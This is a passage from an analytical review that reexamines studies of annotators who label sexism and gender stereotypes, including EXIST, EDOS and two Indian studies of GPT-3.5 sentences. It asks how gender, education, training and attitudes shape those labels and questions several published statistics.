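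Mohammadi and colleagues also compared the majority label among women with the majority label among men. The two matched on 74% of tweets, which the researchers take as a sign of consistency. However, an all-women panel and an all-men panel would have given opposite labels to the other 26%.

Two panels of the same gender would often disagree too, so that quarter can't be attributed to gender on this evidence. If a panel has three members, and every annotator, woman or man, has a 75% chance of giving a tweet its more usual label, the panel's majority gives that label 84.4% of the time. Two such panels match on 0.844² + 0.156² = 74% of tweets, so ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce the whole result. Splitting the same panels in half at random, many times, would show whether women and men disagree more than the random halves do.

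### What the 8% measures

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a tweet's content matters far more than who reads it, and they attribute about 8% of the variance in labels to demographics. The conclusion is sound, but the 8% is not a measurement of demographics. They calculated that differences between tweets, annotators and languages make up 92.3% of the variance, and ascribed the rest to "demographic variables and residual error". The variances they published show what the rest consists of:

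| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

In a model of this type, the residual variance is π² ÷ 3, or about 3.29, whatever the data are. That constant accounts for the entire 8%. Demographic traits enter the model separately, and their share, calculated from the published coefficients and the number of annotators in each group, is roughly 0.5%.

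The second row of the table is more useful for recruiting annotators. After the model adjusts for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, differences between individuals still account for about 13% of the variance, more than 20 times as much as those traits do. So two women of the same age and background can easily differ more from each other than the average woman does from the average man.

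### Ethnicity and region

The model does show some large differences between groups, which Mohammadi and colleagues report as *odds ratios*. The odds of a flag are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice another's when everything else in the model is equal.

| Annotators | Compared with | Odds ratio |
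|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.06 |
| Aged 23–45 | Aged 18–22 | 1.03 |
| Aged 46 or over | Aged 18–22 | 1.12 |
| Black | White | 5.50 |
| Latino | White | 0.46 |
| High school only | Bachelor's degree | 0.63 |
| Master's degree | Bachelor's degree | 1.05 |
| Living in Africa | Living in Europe | 0.06 |
| Living in the Americas | Living in Europe | 1.45 |

The ratios for gender, age, a master's degree and living in the Americas were not statistically significant.

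Demographics explain little of the variance even though Black annotators have an odds ratio of 5.50. This is partly because the ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. It would raise a 50% chance of a flag to 85%, but a 1% chance only to 5%, and a 99% chance to 99.8%. Most tweets in this dataset are far from the borderline. A tweet one standard deviation more sexist than average has about 330 times the average tweet's odds of a flag, so a factor of 5.50 rarely changes the label. Also, only about 35 of the roughly 650 annotators were Black, too few to add much to the total variation even if they label very differently from everyone else.

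The odds ratio of 5.50 for "Black" compares Black annotators with White annotators who also lived in Africa, of whom there were only five. It does not show that Black annotators flagged more tweets overall. All of the Black annotators in the analysis lived in Africa, so their odds ratio relative to White annotators in Europe is the product of the ratios for "Black" and "living in Africa". That product is 0.31, so a Black annotator's odds of flagging a tweet were about a third of those of an otherwise similar White annotator in Europe.

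Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the 5.50 figure to Black annotators' combined experience of racism and sexism, and cite earlier research on Black women. That research may well be right, but a comparison with five people cannot confirm it. The Latino figure is better supported because the data include more than 20 White annotators in the Americas and some Latino annotators in Europe. A Latino annotator in the Americas had about 0.67 times the odds of a similar White European.

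Region may also be partly a proxy for language. Only 24% of the people who labelled English tweets lived in an English-speaking country, while 64% of those who labelled Spanish tweets lived in a Spanish-speaking one. An annotator who doesn't know a slang word for women probably won't flag a tweet that uses it, whatever their views on sexism. *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2024), an earlier study of EXIST annotators, also pointed to country of origin and language background.

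Two later studies of EXIST seem to conflict on whether demographics help predict how someone labels. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) found that a sexism detector predicted each annotator's label better when given that person's demographic traits, especially on tweets that annotators disagreed about. But Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, sorted the 348 English annotators into three groups by how they labelled and found no significant link between these groups and any single trait. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the link was 0.13 for ethnicity and below 0.07 for gender and age.

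The findings may be compatible. The 725 annotators had 266 combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country, an average of fewer than three people each. A detector that is given all five traits may therefore be learning the habits of particular people rather than those of a group.

The three groups flagged on average 22%, 44% and 64% of their tweets, and individual annotators ranged from 10.5% to 93%. Some of that range comes from the tweets, because each panel of six annotators labelled a different set of about 57. Women and men were spread almost evenly over the three groups.

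Both analyses by Mohammadi and colleagues gave consistent results for gender, but the question is still open for ethnicity. The 2026 analysis looked at one trait at a time in a pool that was about 75% White, so it could easily have missed a real difference in a small group.

### Other kinds of text

Before the EXIST analyses, the main evidence against a gender effect came from Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*. They reanalysed four datasets, none of them about sexism, in which people had judged the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of word pairs, how positive or negative a text was, and whether a speaker believed a statement.

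Their method includes the comparison with random groups that the 74% figure lacks. They measured the gap between women's and men's ratings, then shuffled the annotators into two random groups of the same sizes up to 10,000 times and measured the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The only gap that passed this test was in how people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and how strongly. Men more often chose the "somewhat" options, while women more often chose neutral or the extremes. This result is a little doubtful because Biester and colleagues decided which gap to test after looking at charts of the ratings, which makes a false positive more likely. They also checked whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and found no significant difference.

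A small panel can make individual differences look like gender differences. In the headline ratings, the three men appeared to see less emotion than the three women, but the difference was due to one or two people with extreme rating habits.

Biester and colleagues warned against applying their result to tasks such as hate speech detection, where some annotators belong to the targeted group and earlier studies had found differences between women and men. The EXIST analysis has since examined one such task and again found no significant difference between them, which makes a large gender effect less plausible than it was in 2022.

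Men sometimes apply more labels than women do. In *P1SCO* (2026), they applied more per text when marking social aspects such as conflict, support and status. Where men saw status, women often chose "other". The test for this difference over status counts every label separately, as the pooled EXIST analysis did, so it may overstate how certain the difference is.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found that annotators' backgrounds influenced their answers in all four tasks of POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations they built to study this question. According to Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, the dataset's 1,484 annotators stated their gender, race, age, occupation and education, and two of the tasks were to rate how offensive and how polite a text was. Pei and Jurgens regard the differences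 on the more subjective tasks as legitimate differences of opinion, not mistakes.

This conflicts with the EXIST results less than it seems to. 45,000 annotations are enough to detect quite small effects, and a real effect may still explain little of the total variation. Pei and Jurgens also compared their labels with those in existing datasets, and suspect that a demographically skewed group produced the older labels. Even a small difference between groups can shift a dataset's overall flagging rate if almost all the annotators come from one group.

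### Noticing a stereotype and being bothered by it

An annotator can recognise a stereotype without minding it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the two reactions separately in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, using photo search errors such as a search for "oven" that returns pictures of women with no oven in them.

Wang and colleagues first asked 80 people in the United States which everyday objects Americans associate with women or men, not which associations they held themselves. Of those who saw each item, 17 of 20 said Americans associate hair dryers with women, and 12 of 23 said the same of ovens. But in their next experiments, the researchers used the oven as the most harmful stereotype about women and the hair dryer as the least harmful, even though more people had recognised the hair dryer stereotype.

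Next, 50 women and 50 men rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found various errors. Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors, such as a false match between women and bowls. The difference for men was 0.18 points and not statistically significant. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures don't overlap, so the gap between women and men is probably real.

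A larger experiment with 300 people found a smaller gap. Participants were asked about specific feelings, such as being upset or ashamed, and the difference between stereotype-reinforcing and neutral errors was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Both differences were significant, so men also seem to mind such errors, though less than women do.

The men in this experiment were more bothered by errors that broke a stereotype, such as a search for skirts that returned pictures of men, than by errors that reinforced one. They rated the stereotype-breaking errors 0.34 points higher, while women rated them 0.25 points lower. The men's reaction was strongest for things people wear, such as lipstick. Wang and colleagues suggest that some men feel that such errors threaten their masculinity, or that hostility to transgender people contributes. They argue that developers shouldn't simply try to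 minimise whatever people report as harmful.

These experiments used images, and people may react differently to a paragraph of polite text. Still, the results suggest that an annotator's gender matters more for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that women and men mostly hold the same gender stereotypes, so women and men may well agree on whether an output contains one. They are more likely to disagree on whether it is offensive, harmful or "problematic". Asked that question, a panel of men might pass the story in which Sara makes everyone feel welcome, even though it contains a gender stereotype, and flag one about a father who wears lipstick, even though it doesn't.

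### Why there is so little evidence on non-binary annotators

Studies that compare annotators by gender nearly always compare women with men. EXIST recorded only "male" or "female". Wang and colleagues used a survey platform that offered the same two options, which they call a harmful limitation. Biester and colleagues left non-binary people out of their analysis for lack of data. One dataset in their study had more than 1,400 annotators, of whom one was non-binary.

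Asking a better question is necessary, but a general pool may still include too few non-binary annotators to measure a difference. If 1% of annotators are non-binary, a pool the size of POPQUORN's would include about 15 of them. If individuals' flag rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the average for 15 people is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so a true difference of 5 points could not be reliably detected. Narrowing the uncertainty to 2 points would take more than 200 non-binary annotators, or a general pool of over 20,000 people. In practice, a team would have to recruit non-binary annotators deliberately.

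Researchers can also drop small groups during analysis. Following Pei and Jurgens, Mohammadi and colleagues removed groups that made up less than 2% of their annotators, including the three Middle Eastern annotators. The rule is reasonable, since three people cannot represent a region. But a reader who sees only the final table could easily conclude that nobody outside the listed groups labelled anything differently.

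A team can still learn from one or two non-binary annotators if it doesn't use their labels to estimate a group average. One person is enough to point out, for instance, that a model gives every character in its stories a traditional male or female role. The team can then examine that pattern directly.

### An all-women pool

EDOS contains 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Kirk and colleagues trained 19 women to label them, and three of the women read each comment. If they disagreed about whether a comment was sexist, an expert decided. The four experts were also women, two of them researchers on the project and two of them among the most experienced annotators.

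Kirk and colleagues recruited only women, both to reduce implicit bias in the labels and to involve the people whom sexist comments harm in building tools against such comments. The first reason is a prediction about the labels, and the EXIST results give it little support. The second would hold even if women and men labelled every comment identically, because it concerns who takes part. All 12 annotators who answered a survey had seen others become targets of online sexism, and seven had been targets themselves.

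The 12 annotators were all women by design, but they were also alike in other ways. Eleven were aged 30 or under, 11 had a university degree, and most were White. All lived in the United Kingdom, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect few cultural viewpoints, mainly Western and English-speaking ones. Older women or women without a degree might label the same text differently, and readers told only that the annotators were women would not know that the pool included few from either group.

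The annotators' gender did not prevent them from mislabelling some comments. Two of the researchers, both women, reviewed 100 comments that the ten best detectors had all apparently got wrong. In 24 cases, they decided that the label was wrong and the detectors were right. Some of these comments were stereotypes phrased as speculation, which the annotators had not flagged. The 100 comments were unusually hard, so the error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower.

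An all-women pool suits EDOS better than it would suit a general check of model outputs, because EDOS covers only sexism against women. A model can also stereotype men, for example as hopeless with children or unable to talk about their feelings. EDOS cannot show whether hiring only women changed the labels, because no men labelled the same comments under the same guidelines. If a small group of equally trained men had also labelled a few hundred of the comments, the two sets of labels could have been compared.

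## Does an annotator's education or training change what gets flagged?

Besides sharing a gender, the EDOS annotators had all labelled hate speech before and received training for the project, and nearly all of those who answered the survey were graduates. If they flagged different comments from other people, any of these could be the reason.

Researchers who call their annotators educated may mean that the annotators have many years of formal education, know something about gender research, have practice in labelling text, or read the language well. These often go together, but a physicist with a doctorate may never have thought about gender stereotypes, and someone who left school at 16 to work in a women's shelter may have discussed them every week for 20 years.

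Schooling, knowledge of gender research, practice and fluency in English could each affect what an annotator notices in the story of Tom and Sara. Schooling makes long written instructions easier to follow, and knowledge of gender research helps annotators recognize the pattern they are looking for. Practice helps them apply a rule consistently across hundreds of texts. Someone who struggles to read English may understand what happened at the launch but miss how the story divides the credit.

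No published study appears to have given the same model outputs to annotators with different levels of education or training, under the same conditions, and compared what they flagged. The available evidence comes from other kinds of text, or from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

### Years of schooling

People with less schooling don't consistently flag less. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) compared crowd workers who had at most finished high school with workers who had more education. Both groups had checked Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, and the comparison used 3,968 comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. The researchers trained 20 automatic detectors on each group's labels and compared the detectors.

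Detectors trained on the less educated group's labels caught more attacks, with about the same rate of false alarms. On a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, they scored 0.873 when tested on labels from a mix of the two groups, while detectors trained on the more educated group's labels scored 0.839. The detectors trained on the less educated group's labels also predicted the more educated group's labels better than detectors trained on that group's own labels (0.861 compared with 0.830). Agreement within each group was almost the same, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.49 and 0.48.

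So a degree doesn't seem necessary for noticing an insult, but these results don't establish that less schooling helps. Al Kuwatly and colleagues compared one trait at a time, and the two groups may also have differed in age or first language, which both made a difference in the same collection. Their significance test also treats the 20 detectors as independent, although they all drew on the same pool of annotators, so it can't show whether a new pool would have the same gap. Mohammadi and colleagues found the opposite in EXIST, where high school leavers flagged less than people with a bachelor's degree.

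*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) gives another reason not to expect schooling to have one general effect. It tested whether three language models' labels matched those of annotators at some education levels more than others on four labelling tasks. There was no clear lean toward any education level, and the small differences varied by dataset.

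First language made a somewhat larger difference than schooling in the Wikipedia comments. Detectors trained on native English speakers' labels scored 0.816, and those trained on non-native speakers' labels scored 0.764. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers missed attacks that native speakers recognised. If they miss personal attacks, which are often blunt, they could easily miss a stereotype in a polite story that depends on a choice between two ordinary words.

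People with similar schooling can also differ in how much they rely on stereotypes. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) asked nine college-age participants at a French university to guess the gender of 100 hospital patients on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The researchers showed them facts such as occupation, marital status and smoking, after removing the grammatical endings that reveal gender in French. Five of the nine relied on stereotypes, for example by guessing that manual workers were men and homemakers were women, while the other four mostly stayed near the middle of the scale.

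That experiment measured whether people use stereotypes, which is different from spotting them in something a model wrote. A participant who guesses "male" for a factory worker knows the stereotype and might therefore recognise it quickly in a story, or might find it so natural that it doesn't stand out. Since the task asked for a guess, some of the five may have made sensible ones from real employment patterns. Ngo and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of their method and note that a group this highly educated may not show the full variety of gender stereotypes.

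### Graduates and rural women judge GPT-3.5's sentences

Two studies from India with the same lead researcher come closest to a comparison on model outputs. Both used best-worst scaling on sentences that GPT-3.5 had generated to be biased. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada and colleagues recruited graduates from their own research institute. A year later, in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) used the method in Kannauj, a rural district of Uttar Pradesh, to include women whose views such datasets normally leave out.

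| | English sentences | Hindi sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12 men and 8 women from Microsoft Research India | 15 women from low-income rural households |
| Schooling | At least an undergraduate degree | A third had not passed tenth grade |
| Prior knowledge | "some basic understanding of gender bias" | Not a condition of taking part |
| Text | 1,000 sentences as GPT-3.5 wrote them | 2,000 sentences translated from English by hand |
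| Preparation | A personal briefing from the researchers | Two hours of training by video |
| Judgements | 5,285 | 261 sets of four per woman, or 3,915 in all |
| Consistency | Split-half reliability of 0.86 | Agreement of 0.08 |

The women's agreement was close to zero. When the researchers removed answers given in less than 30 seconds, it rose only to 0.11. In 30% of the answers, the annotator chose the same sentence as both the most and the least biased of the four.

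The two figures in the last row of the table measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much schooling improves a person's ability to see bias. The 0.86 is the reliability of sentence scores that each average about ten judgements. The 0.08 describes how far individual women agreed, although the researchers don't say which statistic they used. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single judgement by one of the graduates would have a reliability of just under 0.4. That is still well above 0.08, but the gap is less than half the one in the table.

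The graduates' annotations were highly reliable, but they didn't catch everything. One sentence described a man's boring room, "as if he had no interest" in a space that reflected his tastes. Hada and colleagues regard this as a stereotype about men, but the annotators' choices gave it a score of just 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentence about a woman who delayed a trip by taking forever to get ready scored 0.61.

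The 30% is more informative than either agreement figure, because random tapping would name the same sentence as both the most and the least biased 25% of the time, while someone who understood the task would almost never do so. The women's answers look no better than random on this point, which suggests that many of them didn't know what the app was asking them to do. Answers like these can't show whether the women recognise gender bias.

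Interviews after the study support this reading. Most of the women said they hadn't understood the video training, and some had struggled to connect to it at all. They found the formal Hindi of the sentences hard to follow, and some of the sentences made no sense to them.

Native Hindi speakers who then reviewed the whole collection largely agreed with the women. About 30% of the sentences didn't fit life in rural India. About 11% had no clear meaning in translation, such as one about a country discovering new land. Another 17% contained words like "dating" or "cowboy", and 2% described things unfamiliar in India generally, such as Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn. Annotators saw four sentences at a time, so if the unsuitable sentences were evenly distributed, about three quarters of the sets contained at least one.

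Translation can also remove the bias. In a separate test, Hada and colleagues machine-translated 200 sentences that existing English and Chinese collections list as biased. Only 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones still showed a bias that made sense in India. The researchers translated the sentences for the rural study by hand because machine translation had failed their checks, so the bias in those sentences was probably preserved more often. But if a sentence lost its stereotype in translation, an annotator was right not to flag it. The question annotators were asked is also hard to translate, because everyday Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias", only words closer to "discrimination", "favouritism" or "exclusion".

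Working in Hindi does not by itself keep annotators from agreeing. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), three annotators labelled 50 pairs of model-written stories in each language and agreed slightly more often on the Hindi stories than on the English ones, where kappa was 0.66.

The two Indian studies therefore differ in schooling, language, translation, how well the sentences fit the reader's life, the kind of training, and the gender of the pool. The Hindi results also suffered from having fewer judgements, with about eight per sentence on average, compared with 16 to 24 for each English one. Schooling may well have mattered too, since the women had to learn an abstract ranking task from a formal explanation, but the data can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

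A workshop in the same project suggests that gender training also has limits. The participants were 14 women aged 18 to 24 in Lucknow, most of them studying for a degree and already familiar with gender issues from earlier events run by a women's organisation. They said at the start that they understood gender bias, but several then confused sex with gender. When the facilitators asked them to invent stories about two frogs, they tended to call the female frog "afraid" and "weak" and the male frog "brave" and "curious". The participants also produced more than 80 sentences, in their own words, that showed the biases women face in daily life.

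### Experts, trained annotators and crowd workers

Comparisons between experts and crowd workers show much larger gaps than those by schooling, but they too change several things at once. The most striking result comes from the preparations for EDOS. Kirk and colleagues took 200 comments with labels they trusted, 57 sexist and 143 not, and gave them to 176 crowd workers, seven per comment, and separately to the 19 women they later hired.

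| Share of correct majority labels | Crowd workers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist comments | 96% | 96% on all 200 comments |
| Comments that are not sexist | 4% | (included above) |
| Which of four kinds of sexism | 28% | 84% |
| Which of 11 narrower kinds | 14% | 72% |

The crowd missed almost no sexist comments only because it flagged nearly everything. Judging from the percentages, the majority labeled about 192 of the 200 comments sexist. It was right on about 30% of the 200, compared with the 28.5% it would have scored by flagging every comment. A team that checked only whether its annotators caught the sexist comments would have rated this crowd as highly as the trained women.

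Kirk and colleagues sensibly took the result as a reason to pay for trained annotators for their project, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of training than it appears. The 19 women had all passed a screening on 200 comments, which excluded anyone who did badly. They also had earlier experience with hate speech, were paid £16 an hour and could ask the researchers questions. The team that wrote the guidelines also supplied the "correct" labels, and the training taught the women to apply those guidelines.

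It is also hard to believe that seven ordinary readers would nearly always find a harmless comment sexist. Many of the comments came from forums hostile to women, so the workers may have flagged general nastiness. They may also have assumed that every comment was sexist and that their job was to say how.

A second comparison makes the last explanation more plausible. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 American crowd workers to label tweets sent to women in public life. Two of the researchers had already labelled the tweets, and an expert in discrimination and media law had decided the final labels. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled 15 others as one of five kinds of hate speech or as "not hate speech".

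| Share of crowd labels that said "hate speech" | Two possible answers | Six possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that the expert called hate speech | 50% | 75% |
| Tweets that the expert did not | 28% | 50% |

The same workers flagged far more tweets of both kinds when they had six answers to choose from. They were hardly better at telling the two kinds apart, since the difference between the rows grew only from about 23 to 25 percentage points. The workers always saw the longer list second and with different tweets, so the list may not be the only cause. Judged only by how many hateful tweets they caught, the workers would seem to have improved by half.

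The workers also disagreed with the expert about what hate speech is. Four of the tweets contained threats or violent abuse, yet 25 of the 47 yes/no labels on them were "not hate speech". Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowd workers, several of whom stressed free speech and wanted clear evidence of hatred before they would use the label. Such disagreement is partly a difference of opinion about a legal and moral term, and the researchers say that expert labels are not the same as the truth. Experts and crowds might agree more on whether a story contains a gender stereotype, because that question is less political.

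Experts also disagree with one another. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset on misogyny, two to four experts read each of 450 posts. The share of posts counted as hate speech is 38% (172 posts) if all the experts who read a post must agree, and 64% (288 posts) if one is enough. More than one expert named the kind of misogyny in 185 posts, and they all chose the same kind in 93 of those. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) used nine specialists in gender studies to label political tweets, but no non-specialists read the same tweets, so the effect of specialist knowledge can't be measured from these labels.

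An older study by Waseem tested whether better labels produce better hate speech detectors. According to Al Kuwatly and colleagues, detectors trained on expert labels outperformed those trained on amateur ones. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, adds that the study's detectors did not substantially improve on Waseem's previous one.

### What training and practice teach

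Training can teach annotators a rule or teach them to notice more. The best evidence about rules is a randomised experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement. The annotators in *MuSeD* (2025), who looked for sexism in Spanish-language videos, received longer training. They labelled and discussed 50 practice items, then met weekly with an expert on sexism in social media to discuss unclear cases, particularly those where the sexism was implied. *Divided by discipline?* describes a project that went further and held several rounds of discussion to make its annotators more sensitive to gender issues in general.

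Weekly meetings with an expert probably work better than a written rule for subtle stereotypes, because nobody can list every way to imply that women are less competent. The meetings also teach annotators the expert's own idea of what counts as a stereotype. If the expert thinks of sexism mainly as something said about women, the annotators may learn to overlook a story in which every father is useless with a baby. Neither project checked its annotators' labels against a reliable set of answers both before and after training, so the effect on detection is unknown.

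Practice also has mixed effects. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), crowd workers relabelled comments from EDOS and a similar dataset. Each had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.02. A record like this shows that workers finish tasks and that customers accept the results, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise sexism.

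Crowd workers don't always agree so little. In *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), 180 of them labelled documents as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral, with a kappa of 0.575. They had detailed guidelines with examples, and the researchers mixed in test questions with obvious answers. The documents were different and may have been easier, so the higher agreement can't be attributed entirely to better preparation.

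Practice can also leave habits that don't suit the next task. One of the workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed said that earlier jobs had taught her that "true hate speech should have implicit or explicit calls to violence". An annotator who applied that rule to a chatbot's output would not flag any politely worded stereotypes. Another worker avoided personal judgement because some customers refuse to pay for answers they disagree with. Such workers have a reason to guess what the researchers want, which raises agreement and makes it less likely that anyone will point out a stereotype the guidelines left out.

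### Why annotator pools stay educated

When one pool of annotators has an agreement of 0.08 and another a reliability of 0.86, Hada and colleagues recommend improving the training and the task rather than just hiring the second pool again. They call for more intensive training, a check that annotators have understood it, sentences that fit the community and a simpler task. These changes take time and money, whereas graduates at a research institute can handle the existing task as it is, so teams usually rehire the second pool. An app that refused to accept the same sentence twice would have exposed the misunderstanding on the first day, before anyone could mistake it for an inability to see bias.

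Annotators in recent projects usually come from a narrow range of educational backgrounds. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) describes its three annotators as having diverse academic and professional backgrounds, but one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in linguistics, and the third was a master's student. Six annotators labelled sexist videos for *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026): four people from linguistics, an adjunct professor and a doctoral student. Even the three "non-specialists" who labelled Brazilian comments for *MISO-BR* (2026) were two graduates and an undergraduate. The *MISO-BR* researchers list these details because they consider annotators' identity and training part of what defines a misogyny dataset.

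Annotator pools like these can't show whether graduates miss stereotypes that other people would catch. Someone who has cleaned offices for 30 years might notice that a model portrays every cleaner as a grateful woman, but a linguist might notice it just as quickly.

An experiment could separate most of these influences without a large budget. Researchers would recruit people with and without degrees who share a first language, and give them short model-written stories in everyday words, some with a known stereotype and some without. Everyone would practise the task in person until they could do it, and a random half of each group would also spend an hour discussing gender stereotypes. Comparing missed stereotypes and false alarms across the four groups would show the separate effects of the degree and the discussion. The Lucknow workshop's 80 sentences would be a good source of stereotypes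 for the Hindi stories because they came from women describing their own lives.

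## Do attitudes predict an annotator's labels better than demographics do?

In the EXIST tweets, differences between individual annotators accounted for far more of the variation in labels than gender, age, ethnicity, education and region combined. Annotators' beliefs about women and men could be part of the reason. Someone of any gender or level of education who thinks women are naturally suited to looking after others may see no stereotype in the story where Sara makes everyone feel welcome.

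Several research teams have given annotators questionnaires about their attitudes and compared the scores with their labels. Attitudes are often related to how much annotators flag, but the direction depends on the material, and most of the studies are small. One study used output from an image search engine, and the others used text written by people.

### From group averages to individual people

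The *ecological fallacy* is the error of inferring how one person behaves from their group's average. Suppose that women flag 45% of outputs on average and men 40%, and that individuals typically differ from their group's average by 15 percentage points. If a team picks one woman and one man at random, the man will flag more outputs about 41% of the time, so even correct averages are little help in choosing between two people.

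*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. The researchers used social media comments that 5,002 Americans had labelled as toxic or not, about 22 comments each, and compared three versions of the model. The first learned only from each person's earlier labels. The second also had a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same extra component, but with people shuffled into random groups.

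| Whose labels the model predicts | Own labels only | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Real groups gave no statistically significant advantage over random groups or no groups, and the same was true for age, education and sexual orientation.

The model already had about 17 labels from each person, so the experiment shows that demographics add little when someone's own labels are available. Demographics could still help predict the labels of someone new. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect demographic groups to matter more when the text is about those groups, as with gender stereotypes. Even so, the result suggests that a team would learn more about an applicant from a short labeling trial than from a form asking for age and gender.

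Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the English-language EXIST annotators into three groups by how they labelled, and found no clear link between these groups and any demographic trait. They used the share of tweets each person flagged, which ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%, and how often each person agreed with the majority, which ranged from 43.5% to 100%. The group that flagged least had 75 people, the middle group had 224, and the group that flagged most had 49.

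These groups are probably convenient divisions of a continuous range rather than distinct types of people. For the Spanish tweets, the researchers would have chosen two groups by their usual criterion, but one of those included both people who flagged 7% of their tweets and people who flagged 89%, so they chose three. They had no information about attitudes, so the grouping describes how people label but doesn't explain why.

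### Three attitude scales and 43 crowd workers

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* is the most direct test of whether attitudes predict sexism labels. In the study, 43 crowd workers in the United Kingdom relabeled 1,200 posts from EDOS and 400 from a collection of misogynistic Reddit posts, with up to 23 people per post. The workers also filled in three questionnaires from social psychology.

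| Scale | What it measures | A typical statement, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism (6 statements) | Support for tradition, obedience and tough punishment | The country needs discipline and unity behind its leaders |
| Social dominance (4 statements) | Preference for a society where some groups rank above others | Superior groups should dominate inferior ones |
| Hostile neosexism (6 statements) | Belief that feminism goes too far and women exaggerate their problems | Women are easily offended |

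Psychologists link these scales to two forms of sexism. *Hostile sexism* is an openly negative attitude to women, and people who score high on social dominance or neosexism tend to hold it. *Benevolent sexism*, which is associated with authoritarianism, sounds favourable but confines women to traditional roles, for example by praising them as natural carers.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model to compare people with high scores on each scale with people with moderate scores. Its coefficients are changes in the log-odds of a flag, which are easier to read as probabilities:

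| Annotators | Compared with | Coefficient | A 50% chance of a flag becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Moderate | 2.61 | 93% |
| High social dominance | Moderate | −1.71 | 15% |
| High neosexism | Moderate | −1.54 | 18% |
| Men | Women | 1.16 | 76% |

The three attitude effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.039 for each). Men flagged more than women, but this difference was significant only before the correction (p = 0.032 before, p = 0.073 after).

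The evidence that attitudes predict labels and gender doesn't is weak. The p-values, 0.039 and 0.073, are not far apart, and they fall on different sides of the conventional 0.05 cutoff partly because of the choice of correction. Under the stricter Bonferroni method, at most the authoritarianism effect would have remained significant. The estimates are also very imprecise. High authoritarianism could multiply the odds of a flag by anything from about 2 to about 90.

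The authoritarianism result is also odd because the coefficient for "very high" scorers was only 0.73 and not significant. If authoritarian attitudes make people flag more, these annotators should flag at least as much as those one level below. The researchers suggest that uneven group sizes may be responsible. After dropping one annotator who had labelled a single post, they had 42 people across five levels, so one or two unusual individuals could easily produce this pattern.

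### What the low agreement means for these results

The model's coefficients describe how readily annotators choose "sexist", which is different from how well they recognise sexism. The annotators differed greatly in how often they chose that label, and their agreement on individual posts was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02). According to the model, a typical woman with moderate scores on all three scales would flag about 70% of the posts. She would flag 97% if she scored high on authoritarianism, and 8% if she instead scored high on social dominance and neosexism. The original labels marked 22% of the posts as sexist or misogynistic, so someone who flags 97% is barely distinguishing between posts.

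Some of the workers may also have answered carelessly, and the questionnaire scores would not show it. Half the authoritarianism and social dominance statements are worded in the opposite direction, so a person who gives the same answer to every one scores as "moderate", which is the comparison group. In one profile printed in the paper, an annotator rated moderate in authoritarianism strongly agrees both that society doesn't need stricter laws and that it must crack down harder on troublemakers.

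The new majority labels marked 503 posts as sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 originally. The two sets of labels matched on only 70.8% of posts, which implies that the new majority flagged about 312 posts that were not flagged before and cleared about 155 that were. Some of the 312 may be sexist or misogynistic posts that the original labels missed, since those labels contain mistakes too. But the more varied pool was not simply more sensitive, because it cleared nearly half of the posts flagged before.

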